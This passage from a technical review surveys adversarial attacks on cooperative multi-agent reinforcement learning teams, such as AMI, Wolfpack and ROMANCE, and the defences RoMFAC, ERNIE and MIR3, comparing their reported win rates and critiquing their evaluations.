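With a fixed step of 0.1 per change, the team won 83% of its games when the attack targeted the actions that the learned policy chose, but only 2% when the attack targeted the action that the Stalker's own network rated worst. Lin and colleagues suggest that an action is hard to induce when the Stalker values it much less than its preferred action. This doesn't explain the second result well, because the lowest-valued action has the largest gap. A failed attempt may still have pushed the Stalker into some other bad action.

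The team won 28.7% of its games under a simple one-step gradient attack, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. An attack that only makes an agent deviate from its preferred action can do less harm than random actions.

In replays of the most harmful policies, the Stalker left its team at once, hid until the others were almost defeated and then walked towards the enemy to be killed. At times it lured some teammates away, which is the only sign in the paper that the attack changed the decisions of unperturbed agents. Lin and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

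*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) tests an attack in the same battle, again with QMIX and one altered Stalker. (This is a different group from the one that studied robust equilibria.) The attack uses a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, to read the recent history over several time spans, so each alteration builds on earlier ones. Over ten random seeds, it lowered the team's reward and win rate more than five general-purpose attacks did. It also lowered the reward more than FGSMLW, an attack designed for cooperative teams.

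The result confirms that such a team is still easy to defeat, but it adds little evidence about how much stronger attacks have become. The paper shows its multi-agent results only in a chart, and its main experiments concern single agents. Judging by its name, FGSMLW also seems to use a gradient method aimed at the action with the lowest value, a combination that Lin and colleagues had already tested. An iterated version in their tests left the team winning 7.33% of its games, so it was not their strongest attack.

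Two attacks can both make an agent fail but affect its team differently. In a football simulation in the same paper, gradient attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it, while the new attack tended to make the player pass to opponents, which gave them a chance to score.

### Attacks through behaviour alone

An attacker that cannot tamper with an agent's sensors can still influence what the agent sees by behaving strangely in front of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced such attacks between rivals in *Adversarial Policies*. They fixed the victim's policy in a two-player zero-sum game and trained its opponent to exploit it. The attacker does not need to read the victim's network. The victim's observations remain accurate, so it is not a perturbed agent in the usual sense, and the attack is limited only by the moves the game allows, not by ε.

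*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes two follow-ups. Wu and colleagues identified the observation feature to which the victim was most sensitive and directed the attack at it. This made the victim's actions deviate more, though a larger deviation is not always a worse decision. Guo and colleagues extended the method to non-zero-sum games by training the attacker both to raise its own reward and to lower the victim's. These aims coincide in a zero-sum game, but in other games the attacker may have to trade one for the other.

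Li and colleagues, two of whom also led the work on EIR-MAPPO, apply the idea to a cooperative team. Their attack, Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), takes over one agent and does not tamper with the others' observations or policies. Its name comes from the social psychology term for a small group swaying a large one. The controlled agent is Byzantine, so *m* = 1, and any change in its teammates' decisions counts as spread.

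### How AMI measures influence

The attacker cannot read its teammates' policies, so it first trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. An obvious measure of influence is then the mutual information between the attacker's action *x* and a teammate's next action *y*:

$$I(x;y\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid c,x)$$

Here *c* is the current state and the other agents' actions, and *H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain an action is. Mutual information is high when knowing *x* makes *y* much easier to predict.

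However, an attacker can raise this number without influencing anyone. If the attacker always turns towards the enemy that its teammate is about to shoot, its action predicts the teammate's action perfectly, but the teammate would have fired at that enemy anyway. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term, which rewards such conformity. When they restored this term, the attack on a simulated running robot did less harm than the method of Gleave and colleagues.

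The remaining term, *H*(*y* | *c*), also reflects more than the attacker's influence. A teammate that chooses between two actions with equal probability, whatever the attacker does, has the maximum entropy of one bit even though the attacker has no effect on it. This causes little trouble in training, because the teammate's policy is fixed and the attacker can raise the entropy only through its own behaviour. Using the term to measure spread would require comparing it with its value when the first agent acts as trained.

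AMI goes a step further, since an uncertain teammate is not necessarily a harmful one. A second learned policy proposes a target action for each teammate, chosen to hurt the team as much as possible over time. When actions are discrete, the influence score for teammate *i* comes to

$$-2\,(1-p_i)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability that the teammate takes its target action, averaged over the attacker's possible actions. If the attacker raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the score rises from −1.8 to −1.2. Training adds up the scores for all teammates, multiplies the sum by a weight and includes it in the attacker's reward.

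Li and colleagues tested the attack on teams trained with MAPPO in six StarCraft battles and six robot-control tasks, with five random seeds each. It did more harm than the four competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. The paper plots the results as learning curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine. Comparing the attacks with each other is still more informative than comparing them with an unattacked team. The attacker controls the first agent in every task, so the team always loses that agent's help, and differences between attacks must come from what the agent does instead.

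The paper examines one battle in which ten marines face eleven. At the start, the hostile marine draws some of its teammates back, and the team splits into two groups. The enemy kills the first arrivals while the second group is still out of range. The survivors then spread their shots over several enemies instead of concentrating on one at a time, and the hostile marine walks up to the enemy to be killed.

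The influence is uneven even within this team. In the opening moves, the second policy proposed that teammates 3 and 7 go north, which delayed them. It proposed that teammate 9 go west or stand still, but teammate 9 went east regardless. Overall, teammates 3 and 9 were easier to influence, and the policy gave them definite targets. Its targets for teammate 7 were vaguer, which amounts to discouraging the best action without insisting on a particular bad one. An average over the team would hide these differences. (Li and colleagues also tried the attack on physical robots.)

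### Attacking the agents that respond

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack to stop teammates from compensating for a perturbed agent. It disturbs one agent, then the teammates most likely to help it. The attack replaces actions directly and does not change observations, so the attacked agents are Byzantine for a few steps at a time.

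The attack picks a random agent as the first victim and, for one step, replaces its action with the one that minimises the estimated team value. For the next three steps, it does the same to a group of follow-up victims. A separate model predicts how much the whole sequence would lower the team value from different starting times, and the attack favours the times with the largest predicted drop.

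To choose which agents to disturb next, Lee and colleagues calculate how much the first disturbance lowers team value. They then work out how one training update based on that drop would change each teammate's action values. They convert the old and new values into probabilities, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them and select the teammates with the largest divergence. The method predicts which agents would respond without observing their actual responses, and the trained policies receive no such update during the battle.

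The predictions seem sensible in the replays. In one battle, the method selected four of the first victim's teammates: a healer, a unit shielding the victim, and two units firing at the victim's attackers. When Lee and colleagues selected the four nearest teammates instead, the healer and the shielding unit remained free and protected the victim.

The main comparison tests the Wolfpack attack against two others in six battles. One disturbs random agents at random steps with random actions. The other, EGA, maintains a varied collection of trained attackers, each of which picks one victim at a time. All attacks get the same number of steps, but the Wolfpack attack can hit up to four agents in one step. The table gives win rates for teams trained with QMIX, and its third column shows how many actions the Wolfpack attack replaces for each one EGA replaces.

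| Battle | Agents | Actions replaced, relative to EGA | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 1 | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 1 | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 1.75 | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8m | 8 | 2.5 | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 3.25 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| MMM | 10 | 3.25 | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% |
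| Mean | | | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |

On average, the team lost 59 percentage points under the Wolfpack attack and 29 under EGA. Part of this gap arises because the Wolfpack attack replaces more actions. In this respect, the comparison is fair only in the two battles with three agents, because the Wolfpack attack has a single follow-up victim there. It was far more harmful than EGA in the first of these battles and less harmful in the second.

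Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with two other training methods, VDN and QPLEX. Across all three methods, the Wolfpack attack lowered the win rate by about 12 percentage points more than EGA in the two fair battles and by about 36 points more in the other four. The teams in those four battles are also larger, so the extra victims may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 12-point figure is the better guide for a designer who expects an attacker to reach only one agent at a time.

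The results for VDN also raise a doubt about the choice of follow-up victims. VDN defines the team value as the plain sum of the agents' values, so every teammate's value has the same weight whichever agent the attack hits first. The published formula then cannot tell which teammates respond to that particular agent. Yet the Wolfpack attack still cut the average win rate from 95.6% to 44.1%, while EGA cut it only to 73.8%. At least for VDN, the number of victims and the timing probably matter more than finding the responders. (The paper also proposes a defence, called WALL, that trains teams against this attack.)

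### Victims that change at every step

The Wolfpack attack picks its first victim at random. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) instead search at every step for "critical agents", those whose actions matter most at that moment. They also developed RoMFAC, whose model fixes the victims in advance, so an attacker trained for one set of victims needs retraining for another. Their new method addresses this limit.

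Zhou and Liu's method, RTCA, has to estimate how much a set of wrong actions would hurt the team. For this, they learn a new value function while the trained team plays, mixing in some random actions so that the function also covers poor joint actions. QMIX learns its team value assuming that every agent picks its best action, so that value is unsuitable here.

The tester decides how many agents to perturb, and RTCA looks for the combination of victims and actions with the lowest value. With ten agents, 16 actions each and three victims, there are 491,520 combinations at every step. RTCA searches them by differential evolution, which keeps 400 candidate solutions, combines them to produce new ones and retains the better of each pair. A targeted gradient attack then alters the victims' observations to make them take the chosen actions.

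The value function assumes that the team returns to normal play after the current step, apart from occasional random actions. RTCA therefore accounts for the lasting consequences of one bad joint action but does not plan a series of them. It could miss an attack whose early steps do little harm but lead a unit into a trap. Zhou and Liu report that RTCA performs especially well when it attacks few agents.

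*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, a method that learns which agents to attack through reinforcement learning, so it can plan ahead. At each step, one classifier uses the state of the environment to select a single victim, and a second selects the action that the victim should take. Splitting the decision keeps the number of options manageable. For ten agents with 16 actions each, the classifiers choose among ten agents and then 16 actions, instead of among 160 pairs.

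AdapAM trains substitute agents to imitate the victims from recorded observations and actions, then uses the substitutes' gradients to find the false observation, so it does not need to read the victims' networks. The attacker still needs considerable access beforehand, because the threat model lets it control the chosen agent's actions during its own training. Once deployed, the attacker can alter only observations.

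Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with four other attacks in eight environments. They report that AdapAM did the most harm in almost every setting, even against teams trained to be robust, and that it used the smallest alterations and was the hardest to detect.

Both methods expose a gap in defences that rely on beliefs about teammates. EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL assume that a compromised agent stays compromised for the whole episode, so evidence against it accumulates. AdapAM perturbs one agent at a time, which satisfies a limit of *k* = 1 at each step, but it may perturb every agent over an episode. By the time evidence against agent 2 has accumulated, the attack may have moved to agent 3. A designer who sets *k* must therefore specify whether it limits the number of agents perturbed per step or per episode.

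### Chosen victims compared with random ones

The Wolfpack study gives a rough estimate of how much more harm an attack does when it chooses its victim deliberately. On average, EGA lowered the win rate by 9 points more than the random attack for QMIX, 4 points more for VDN and 5 points more for QPLEX. These differences are modest, and they reflect more than the choice of victim, because EGA also selects the moment and the action. The random attack did more harm in six of the 18 comparisons, including the battle with eight marines under all three training methods. The description of the random attack also does not make clear whether it can hit several agents in one step, which would make it stronger.

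In two battles, Lee and colleagues varied parts of the attack separately while keeping the number of attacks the same. Choosing the first victim to minimise the team value, instead of at random, made the attack at most slightly more harmful. The choice of follow-up victims mattered more. The full attack lowered the win rate further than either a version that selected the nearest teammates or one that chose both the follow-up victims and the timing at random.

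The evidence suggests that attackers do more harm by choosing which agents to perturb than by perturbing them at random, but there is no single reliable estimate of how much more. Testing a team by perturbing random agents will probably underestimate the harm from such an attack, though not always by much.

How long an attack lasts can matter more than which agent it targets. Lin et al. and Lee et al. both tested QMIX teams in the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots. Teams won 3.4% of games when one Stalker acted at random throughout, and 80.4% when random disturbances were limited to eight steps. The teams came from separate training runs, but this 77-point gap is much larger than the 26-point gap between EGA and the random attack in the same battle. Win rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many agents were attacked and for how many steps.

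### The victim's failure and its effect on teammates

A cooperative team receives one shared reward, so a drop in that reward is not enough to identify which agent failed. When Lin and colleagues altered one Stalker, the team lost the damage that unit would have done. The other four units also faced more enemy fire because they were outnumbered, and they may have made different decisions than they would have beside a normal Stalker. All three effects lower the team's reward, but only the third involves a change in the teammates' decisions, so it is the effect that training them differently could most directly address.

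A simple control would remove the victim or make it stand still. Any additional loss under the attack, compared with this control, would come from what the victim actively does, including its influence on others. The closest comparison in the 2020 experiment is the Stalker that acts at random, which accounts for 8.90 of the 10.65 points lost. This suggests that deliberate harm adds about 1.75 points, but the estimate is rough because a unit that acts at random can also mislead its teammates.

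Recording each unit's contribution would also help. Lee and colleagues describe a StarCraft reward that adds up the damage done to enemies, 10 points for each kill and 200 for victory. A simulator can count the damage each unit inflicts, so a tester could see whether the unperturbed units also became less effective.

Among these studies, Li and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of harm. They do not perturb the teammates' observations or policies, they compare attacks that all control the same agent, and they show individual teammates' actions. However, their detailed account covers only one battle, and they do not calculate how much of the lost reward came from the teammates' changed decisions. Their influence scores cannot provide that amount, because the scores rely on predicted actions and measure closeness to a harmful target rather than lost reward.

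The Wolfpack attack makes it harder in one respect to separate the direct effects of an attack from its effects on unperturbed agents, because it also takes over the teammates that respond, so their failures become direct effects. But comparing attacks on likely responders with attacks on nearest neighbours gives indirect evidence of what unperturbed agents contribute. Both versions disturb the same number of agents, and disturbing the likely responders does more harm, which suggests that their help had been protecting the team.

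Like Chen and colleagues in their main comparison, He and colleagues judge their multi-agent test by the team's reward and win rate. Zhou and Liu select critical agents by their effect on the team's total value, so an agent may count as critical because it contributes much of that value itself or because other agents depend on it. In the first case, a spare unit could replace the agent's work, while in the second, its teammates need to learn to act without relying on it. Running the same battle without the agent would help distinguish the two cases, and in a simulator this is no harder than running another attack.

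## Training teams to withstand a varying number of perturbed agents

Training a team to withstand attacks involves deciding how many agents to disturb during training. If too few are disturbed, the team may fail when an attacker reaches more of them, but disturbing too many may teach agents to distrust teammates that are working properly. Some methods disturb every agent, some train against a varied set of attackers that each disturb a few agents, and some use no attackers but penalise agents for depending too much on what they observe.

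The usual starting point is M3DDPG, which Shihui Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. It builds on MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which each agent has a centralised critic that takes every agent's action into account. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) describe M3DDPG as a modification that considers the worst-case actions of the other agents. Each agent prepares for the possibility that all its teammates are hostile, so training does not require knowing *m*. This can make agents too cautious, like the robots that never lift the table. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* argues that such agents may not cooperate at all.

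### RoMFAC's action loss

Disturbing every agent is less of a problem when each disturbance is small. In RoMFAC, Zhou and Liu assume that the attacker may perturb every agent's observation, but only within ε. They define an action loss for each agent *j*:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{act}}(\theta^j)=\max_{\hat s^j\in B^j}\left[-\log\pi_{\theta^j}\!\left(z^j\mid\hat s^j,\bar a^j\right)\right]$$

Here θʲ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy network, *z*ʲ is its most probable action in the true state and *ā*ʲ is the average action of its neighbours. The loss is about 0.1 if the agent still takes action *z*ʲ with 90% probability under the worst permitted false state, and about 2.3 if that probability falls to 10%. Training maximises expected reward minus μ times this loss, so μ sets the balance between earning reward and keeping the agent's action the same under false states.

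In each round of training, the agents play with accurate observations and store what happened. For each agent in turn, the algorithm then updates the agent's critic, uses projected gradient descent to find a false state that changes the agent's action, and updates the policy with the resulting loss. Every agent's update therefore involves a false observation, but no agent acts on one during play. The procedure does not use *m* or the identities of the perturbed agents.

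Choosing μ is difficult. Zhou and Liu note that a large weight can make training unstable, while a small one has no effect. They first train the team with μ = 0 until its performance is stable, then raise the weight repeatedly. If *t* counts the rounds after this first phase and each loop lasts *T* rounds, the weight is

$$\mu_t=\bar\mu\,\min\left\{\frac{t\bmod T}{\omega T},\,1\right\}$$

It rises steadily to its maximum μ̄ over the first fraction ω of the loop, stays there until the loop ends, then drops back to zero. RoMFAC uses three loops and keeps ε fixed. According to Zhou and Liu, the repeated rises let agents discover new useful behaviour while becoming more robust.

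The action loss penalises sensitivity to false observations, but as a side effect it also penalises randomness. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability, whatever it observes, is unaffected by false observations, yet its loss is 0.69. RoMFAC would therefore push agents away from random play even in tasks such as the match-and-differ game, where random play can be the safest choice.

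### From no perturbed agents to all 64

Zhou and Liu tested the method in a simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents. The opponents used a different learning method and always had accurate observations. The attack was a ten-step gradient search with ε = 0.075, and each team played 50 rounds for each number of perturbed agents. MFAC is the undefended mean-field method. SA-MFAC follows common single-agent practice, keeping μ fixed while ε gradually increases. Zhou and Liu report these win rates:

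| Perturbed agents | MFAC | SA-MFAC, one loop | SA-MFAC, three loops | RoMFAC, one loop | RoMFAC, three loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 52% | 30% | 52% | 100% |
| 8 | 48% | 42% | 44% | 52% | 92% |
| 16 | 24% | 36% | 32% | 54% | 86% |
| 32 | 0% | 34% | 38% | 46% | 88% |
| 48 | 0% | 30% | 28% | 32% | 88% |
| 64 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 26% | 90% |

The undefended team stops winning once half its agents are perturbed, but its reward falls more evenly. It loses about 1.8 points of reward per perturbed agent when eight are perturbed, 2.7 when 16 are, and between 3.0 and 3.4 from 32 onwards. The total loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of perturbed agents over most of the range. The win rate drops faster because a moderately weakened team already loses nearly every battle.

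The full version of RoMFAC wins at least 86% of its battles at every tested number of perturbed agents. The small differences in win rate between eight and 64 perturbed agents could be due to chance, since a team that wins 45 of 50 battles could have a true win rate from about 79% to 96%.

However, RoMFAC's advantage in robustness over the other defences is smaller than its win rates suggest. When all 64 agents are perturbed, the undefended team's reward falls from 294 to 102, while RoMFAC's falls from 320 to 308. The reward of SA-MFAC with three loops falls even less, from 283 to 275. All the defended teams keep most of their unperturbed reward, and RoMFAC wins far more often mainly because it is the strongest team before any perturbation.

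The reason RoMFAC is stronger without an attack is less clear. Three loops mean more training than one, so comparing the two versions of RoMFAC does not isolate the effect of raising μ repeatedly. Extra training cannot be the whole explanation, because SA-MFAC with three loops won only 30% of its unperturbed battles. But Zhou and Liu seem to have trained only one team with each method. Averaging over 50 rounds evens out luck in battle but not in training, so a second training run might rank the methods differently.

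The second test was a pursuit game with 32 predators and 64 prey. When all 32 predators were perturbed, the undefended predators' reward fell from 3,674 to 1,089, while RoMFAC's fell from 3,845 to 3,714. The published results also list 48 and 64 perturbed agents, which is impossible because there were only 32 predators and Zhou and Liu say they did not perturb the prey's observations. The undefended rewards in these two rows are 979 and 1,000, and RoMFAC's are 3,677 and 3,656. These are close to the values for 32, as one would expect if all three rows describe 32 perturbed predators, so the two extra rows should not count as evidence about larger numbers of perturbed agents.

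Both tests used the kind of attack that RoMFAC trains against, so the results do not show how the team would perform against an attacker that chooses which agents to attack and when based on the effect on the whole battle.

### Smooth policies

Bukharin and colleagues propose a similar penalty in a method called ERNIE. For an agent with observation *o*, it is

$$R(o)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\,\pi(o)\big)$$

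where *D* measures the difference between the agent's responses to the false and the true observation. For policies that randomise, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. The coin-tossing agent has a penalty of zero under this formula, so ERNIE does not discourage randomness as RoMFAC does. As in RoMFAC, every agent receives the penalty and *m* plays no role.

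The argument for the penalty rests on smoothness. Suppose that changing an observation by a distance *x* changes the agent's action probabilities by at most *Lx* in total. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, Bukharin and colleagues prove that false observations can lower the value by at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof covers a single decision-maker, and it applies to a team when all the agents are treated as one. If *m* agents are perturbed and each has smoothness *L*, the joint action probabilities change by at most *mL*ε, so the limit on the loss is *m* times as large as for one perturbed agent. With γ = 0.99 and ten perturbed agents, the limit is informative only if *L*ε is below 0.001.

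According to another theorem, if the environment is smooth, some smooth policy comes close to the best possible value. This guarantee is less reassuring for a team, because the smoothness it provides worsens in proportion to |*A*| log |*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions, which for a team are joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions. The proof also constructs its policy from the values of joint actions, and does not ensure that agents could carry it out separately.

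Penalties of this kind can make training unstable, because a small change in the worst false observation may require a large change in the policy. ERNIE therefore treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The policy is the leader, so each update accounts for how the worst false observation would shift in response. In two traffic simulations, ERNIE performed better with this feature than without it.

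The traffic simulations had four sets of lights in a two-by-two grid. Bukharin and colleagues trained the agents under normal conditions and then changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the road layout, or added noise to the observations. Under each change, the reward of the team trained with ERNIE was more stable than the undefended team's. A team trained with random noise coped well with noisy observations but poorly with different car speeds. Over ten training runs, the best teams from each method performed equally well, but ERNIE produced fewer very bad teams.

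In four small cooperative and competitive games, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level. M3DDPG also gained some resistance to noisy observations, even though it trains only against hostile actions. A Byzantine agent can take any action that a false observation would cause, which makes this result less surprising than Bukharin and colleagues found it.

A variant called ERNIE-A deals with hostile actions by penalising changes in the critic's estimate of team value when up to *k* agents change their actions. Trying every combination would take too long, so the algorithm examines one change at a time and combines the *k* changes with the largest effects. This can miss agents that matter only together, such as the two guards in the earlier example, where silencing either one alone has no effect. Bukharin and colleagues found *k* = 1 sufficient, but their test changed the action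 of only one randomly selected agent, 3% or 5% of the time.

ERNIE also has a version for mean-field methods, in which each agent responds to a summary of the whole population. This version penalises changes in estimated value when the distribution of the agents' states shifts, so it addresses one way perturbations can spread that RoMFAC's loss does not cover. In a navigation task with different numbers of agents, it earned more reward than the undefended method, and its reward fell more slowly as noise increased.

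### Training against a varied set of attackers

A smooth policy reacts less to a disturbance, but agents sometimes need to react more, for example by waiting for a perturbed teammate. They can learn this only if teammates are perturbed during training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this with ROMANCE, a method described in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*.

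The attacker in ROMANCE can replace a limited number of actions per episode. At each step it selects at most one agent, and the selected agent takes the action with the lowest value according to its own network, which makes it Byzantine for that step. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which agent to attack and when, and its input includes the number of attacks it has left. Yuan and colleagues add a term that penalizes attacks so that the attacker does not use them all at the start.

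A team that trains against one attacker may learn only that attacker's habits. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers and repeats a cycle:

1. It selects several attackers from the archive, favouring those that harm the team most.
2. It trains them against the current team, rewarding them for doing harm and for attacking differently from one another.
3. It compares each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ enough, it adds the new one; otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker goes.
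4. It trains the team against the selected attackers.

The archive keeps some earlier attackers available, so the team is less likely to forget how to handle them. When Yuan and colleagues gave little or no weight to variety, the trained team did worse.

They tested ROMANCE in six StarCraft battles, training each team five times with QMIX. The competing methods trained with random disturbances, with one learned attacker (RARL) or with a simpler population of attackers (RAP). Averaged over the six battles, the win rates are:

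| Training | No attack | Random attacks | New learned attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random disturbances | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| One attacker (RARL) | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Simple population (RAP) | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training against a single strong attacker lowered the team's score by eight points when there was no attack, and under random attacks the team did worse than one with no defence. Training against the varied population avoided both problems.

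The last column favours ROMANCE, however, because Yuan and colleagues produced the new attackers by running their own method again. The new attackers were therefore of the same kind as those used in training, and they all forced their victims to act by the same rule. Their strength also seems to depend on details of the set-up. When Lee and colleagues later used this attack (called EGA in their comparison with Wolfpack) on undefended QMIX teams in the same six battles, the teams won 70% of their games on average, compared with 32% here.

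Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of attacks in the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. All the defended teams had trained with eight attacks per episode.

| Attacks per episode in the test | No disturbances | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 66.7% |
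| 12 | 6.4% | 25.9% | 25.8% | 48.6% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 41.5% |

No team's win rate drops sharply as soon as the number of attacks exceeds eight. The team trained with ROMANCE wins 57% of the time under 11 attacks, about the same as the undefended team under six, so in this battle the training lets a team take roughly five more attacks with about the same win rate.

The limit restricts the number of attacks rather than the number of agents attacked. Eight attacks could all hit one Stalker or be spread across all five units. Because the attacker selects at most one agent per step, the team never trains with two agents attacked in the same step. The test therefore shows how the team copes with more frequent disturbances, but provides little evidence about a larger *m*.

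Replays suggest that the team learned to help attacked teammates. In one battle, the attacker drew a unit away from its group. The team trained without a defense attacked without that unit and suffered heavy losses, while the ROMANCE team retreated until the unit could rejoin. When an attack stopped the ROMANCE team's healer from treating a dying marine, healthy units moved forward to shield the marine.

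Lee and colleagues take a similar approach in WALL, which trains the team against the Wolfpack attack. Because this attack can hit several agents in one step, the team trains with more than one agent failing at once. They report a significant improvement in robustness. But they fix the number of follow-up victims for each battle, so WALL also trains for a particular number of victims.

### Penalising dependence on the past

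In a large team, training against attackers cannot cover every possible set of compromised agents. The method in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, called MIR3, avoids this problem by training with *m* = 0 throughout. Its aim is still to do well both with and without compromised agents:

$$\max_\pi\left(V_\pi+\mathbb E_C\left[\min_{\hat\pi_C}V_{\pi_{-C},\hat\pi_C}\right]\right)$$

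where *C* is the set of compromised agents and the expectation averages over the possible sets. Instead of simulating them, MIR3 changes the reward at each step to

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t)$$

where *I*(*h<sub>t</sub>*; *a<sub>t</sub>*) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. A compromised agent changes what its teammates see, so agents that rely less on their histories should be harder to mislead. MIR3 thus tries to weaken in advance the responses that the AMI attack exploits.

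During MIR3 training, the team plays normally, a separate network estimates an upper limit on the mutual information, and the algorithm subtracts λ times the estimate from the reward. Any standard method can then update the policies. To limit computation in large teams, MIR3 makes a single estimate for the whole team from the global state.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* presents a proof that this reward gives a lower bound on a version of the objective with added entropy terms. The proof assumes that the agents' possible histories are uniformly covered, which the paper acknowledges may not hold in practice. A more serious limitation is that the proof drops the team's reward under attack, a step that is valid only if this reward cannot be negative. The remaining terms include the reward without an attack and the mutual information. The bound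 would hold even for a team that earned nothing under attack, so it cannot show how much reward a team would keep.

Low mutual information does not guarantee robustness either. Two robots that always lift the table have zero mutual information because their actions never vary. If an attacker makes one of them wait, the reward still falls from 1 to −1 at every step. The penalty can limit how much a compromised agent changes its teammates' decisions, but not how much its own actions directly reduce the shared reward.

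The case for MIR3 therefore rests on its experiments. In six StarCraft battles, the researchers trained each team five times, fixed its policies and trained a new attacker to control one of its agents. They gave the team extra units (four marines against three, for example) because the remaining agents could not win with the usual numbers. MIR3 did better under attack than M3DDPG, ERNIE and the other competing methods, whether the underlying method was MADDPG or QMIX. It also did better when the researchers added a fifth marine and let the attacker control two. Most of these results appear as charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

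In the battle with four marines, the undefended MADDPG agents followed the hostile unit forward without shooting. Agents with the competing defences were rarely misled but no longer concentrated their fire, which fits the complaint that these defences are too pessimistic. The MIR3 agents ignored the hostile unit and kept shooting at the same targets. In follow-up tests, the competing methods withstood the attackers they had trained against but not newly trained ones. MIR3 does not train against attackers, so every attack in its tests was new to it.

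The researchers also added random noise to every agent's observations, made agents repeat their previous action with 30% probability, and made the enemy more skilled. MIR3 handled these disturbances better than undefended MADDPG and the methods that train for the worst case. It also outperformed EIR-MAPPO in simulated drone tasks. EIR-MAPPO identified the unreliable agents accurately, but the researchers argue that it had trained too little on each of the many possible cases to respond well.

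The result depends on λ. In the battle with four marines, values up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved normal performance. Above that, the agents made too little use of their histories, and performance collapsed both with and without an attack. A designer can therefore choose λ without simulating an attacker, by raising it until normal performance begins to drop. It is uncertain whether performance with and without an attack would also collapse together in other tasks.

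MIR3 increased training time by 3% to 55%, depending on the task and the underlying method. The methods that simulate threats took 21% to 149% longer than MIR3.

### Which number to train with

The methods differ in what they disturb as well as in how many agents they disturb:

| Method | Disturbed in training | Tests with other numbers | Performance without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoMFAC | Every agent's observation, in separate updates | 0 to 64 of 64 agents | Higher than undefended |
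| ERNIE | Every agent's observation, in separate updates | One agent's actions, with the ERNIE-A variant | Similar to undefended |
| ROMANCE | One agent's action per step, up to a limit | 6 to 14 attacks after training with 8 | Similar to undefended |
| MIR3 | Nothing | One or two hostile agents; noise in every agent's observations | Similar or slightly higher |

Assuming that every agent is perturbed works well for small observation errors, because each agent only has to respond steadily to small changes and can still rely on its teammates. But assuming that every agent's actions are hostile removes the reason to cooperate. The MIR3 paper criticises both ERNIE and M3DDPG for treating all agents as potential adversaries, but the criticism fits M3DDPG better, since ERNIE's basic penalty does not make an agent expect hostile teammates.

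Training with every agent perturbed also does not ensure robustness when only one is perturbed, because a penalty is not a worst-case guarantee. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that a team that is robust when all agents are perturbed may not be robust when only one is. RoMFAC's results show no such failure between eight and 64 perturbed agents, but Zhou and Liu did not test it with only one perturbed agent.

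Sampling many attacks is the only one of these strategies that can teach agents to make up for a failing teammate, but it also depends most on the designer's guesses about the number and timing of attacks. A penalty on dependence needs no such guesses and takes less compute to train, but it may discourage useful reactions as well as harmful ones. The ROMANCE agents that waited for a lost unit had to notice that it was missing, and a large λ would make that harder to learn.

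None of the methods in the table clearly reduced normal performance, but robust training can do so: in battles without an attack, RARL lost eight points and SA-MFAC lost 14. The better results also come from settings that the researchers chose for the tasks they tested, so a designer with a new task would have to find suitable values of μ, λ or the attack limit again.

The strategies could be combined. ERNIE's penalty changes only the policies' training objective, so a designer could add it while training the team against varied attackers. The penalty would then protect against small errors in any number of observations, while training against the attackers would prepare the team for a few agents that behave very badly. Zhou and Liu varied the number of perturbed agents from zero to *n* in large steps, but a fair test would include every number in that range and use an attacker that plans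 ahead and is trained against the finished team.

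## Guarantees for trained policies and the filtering of messages

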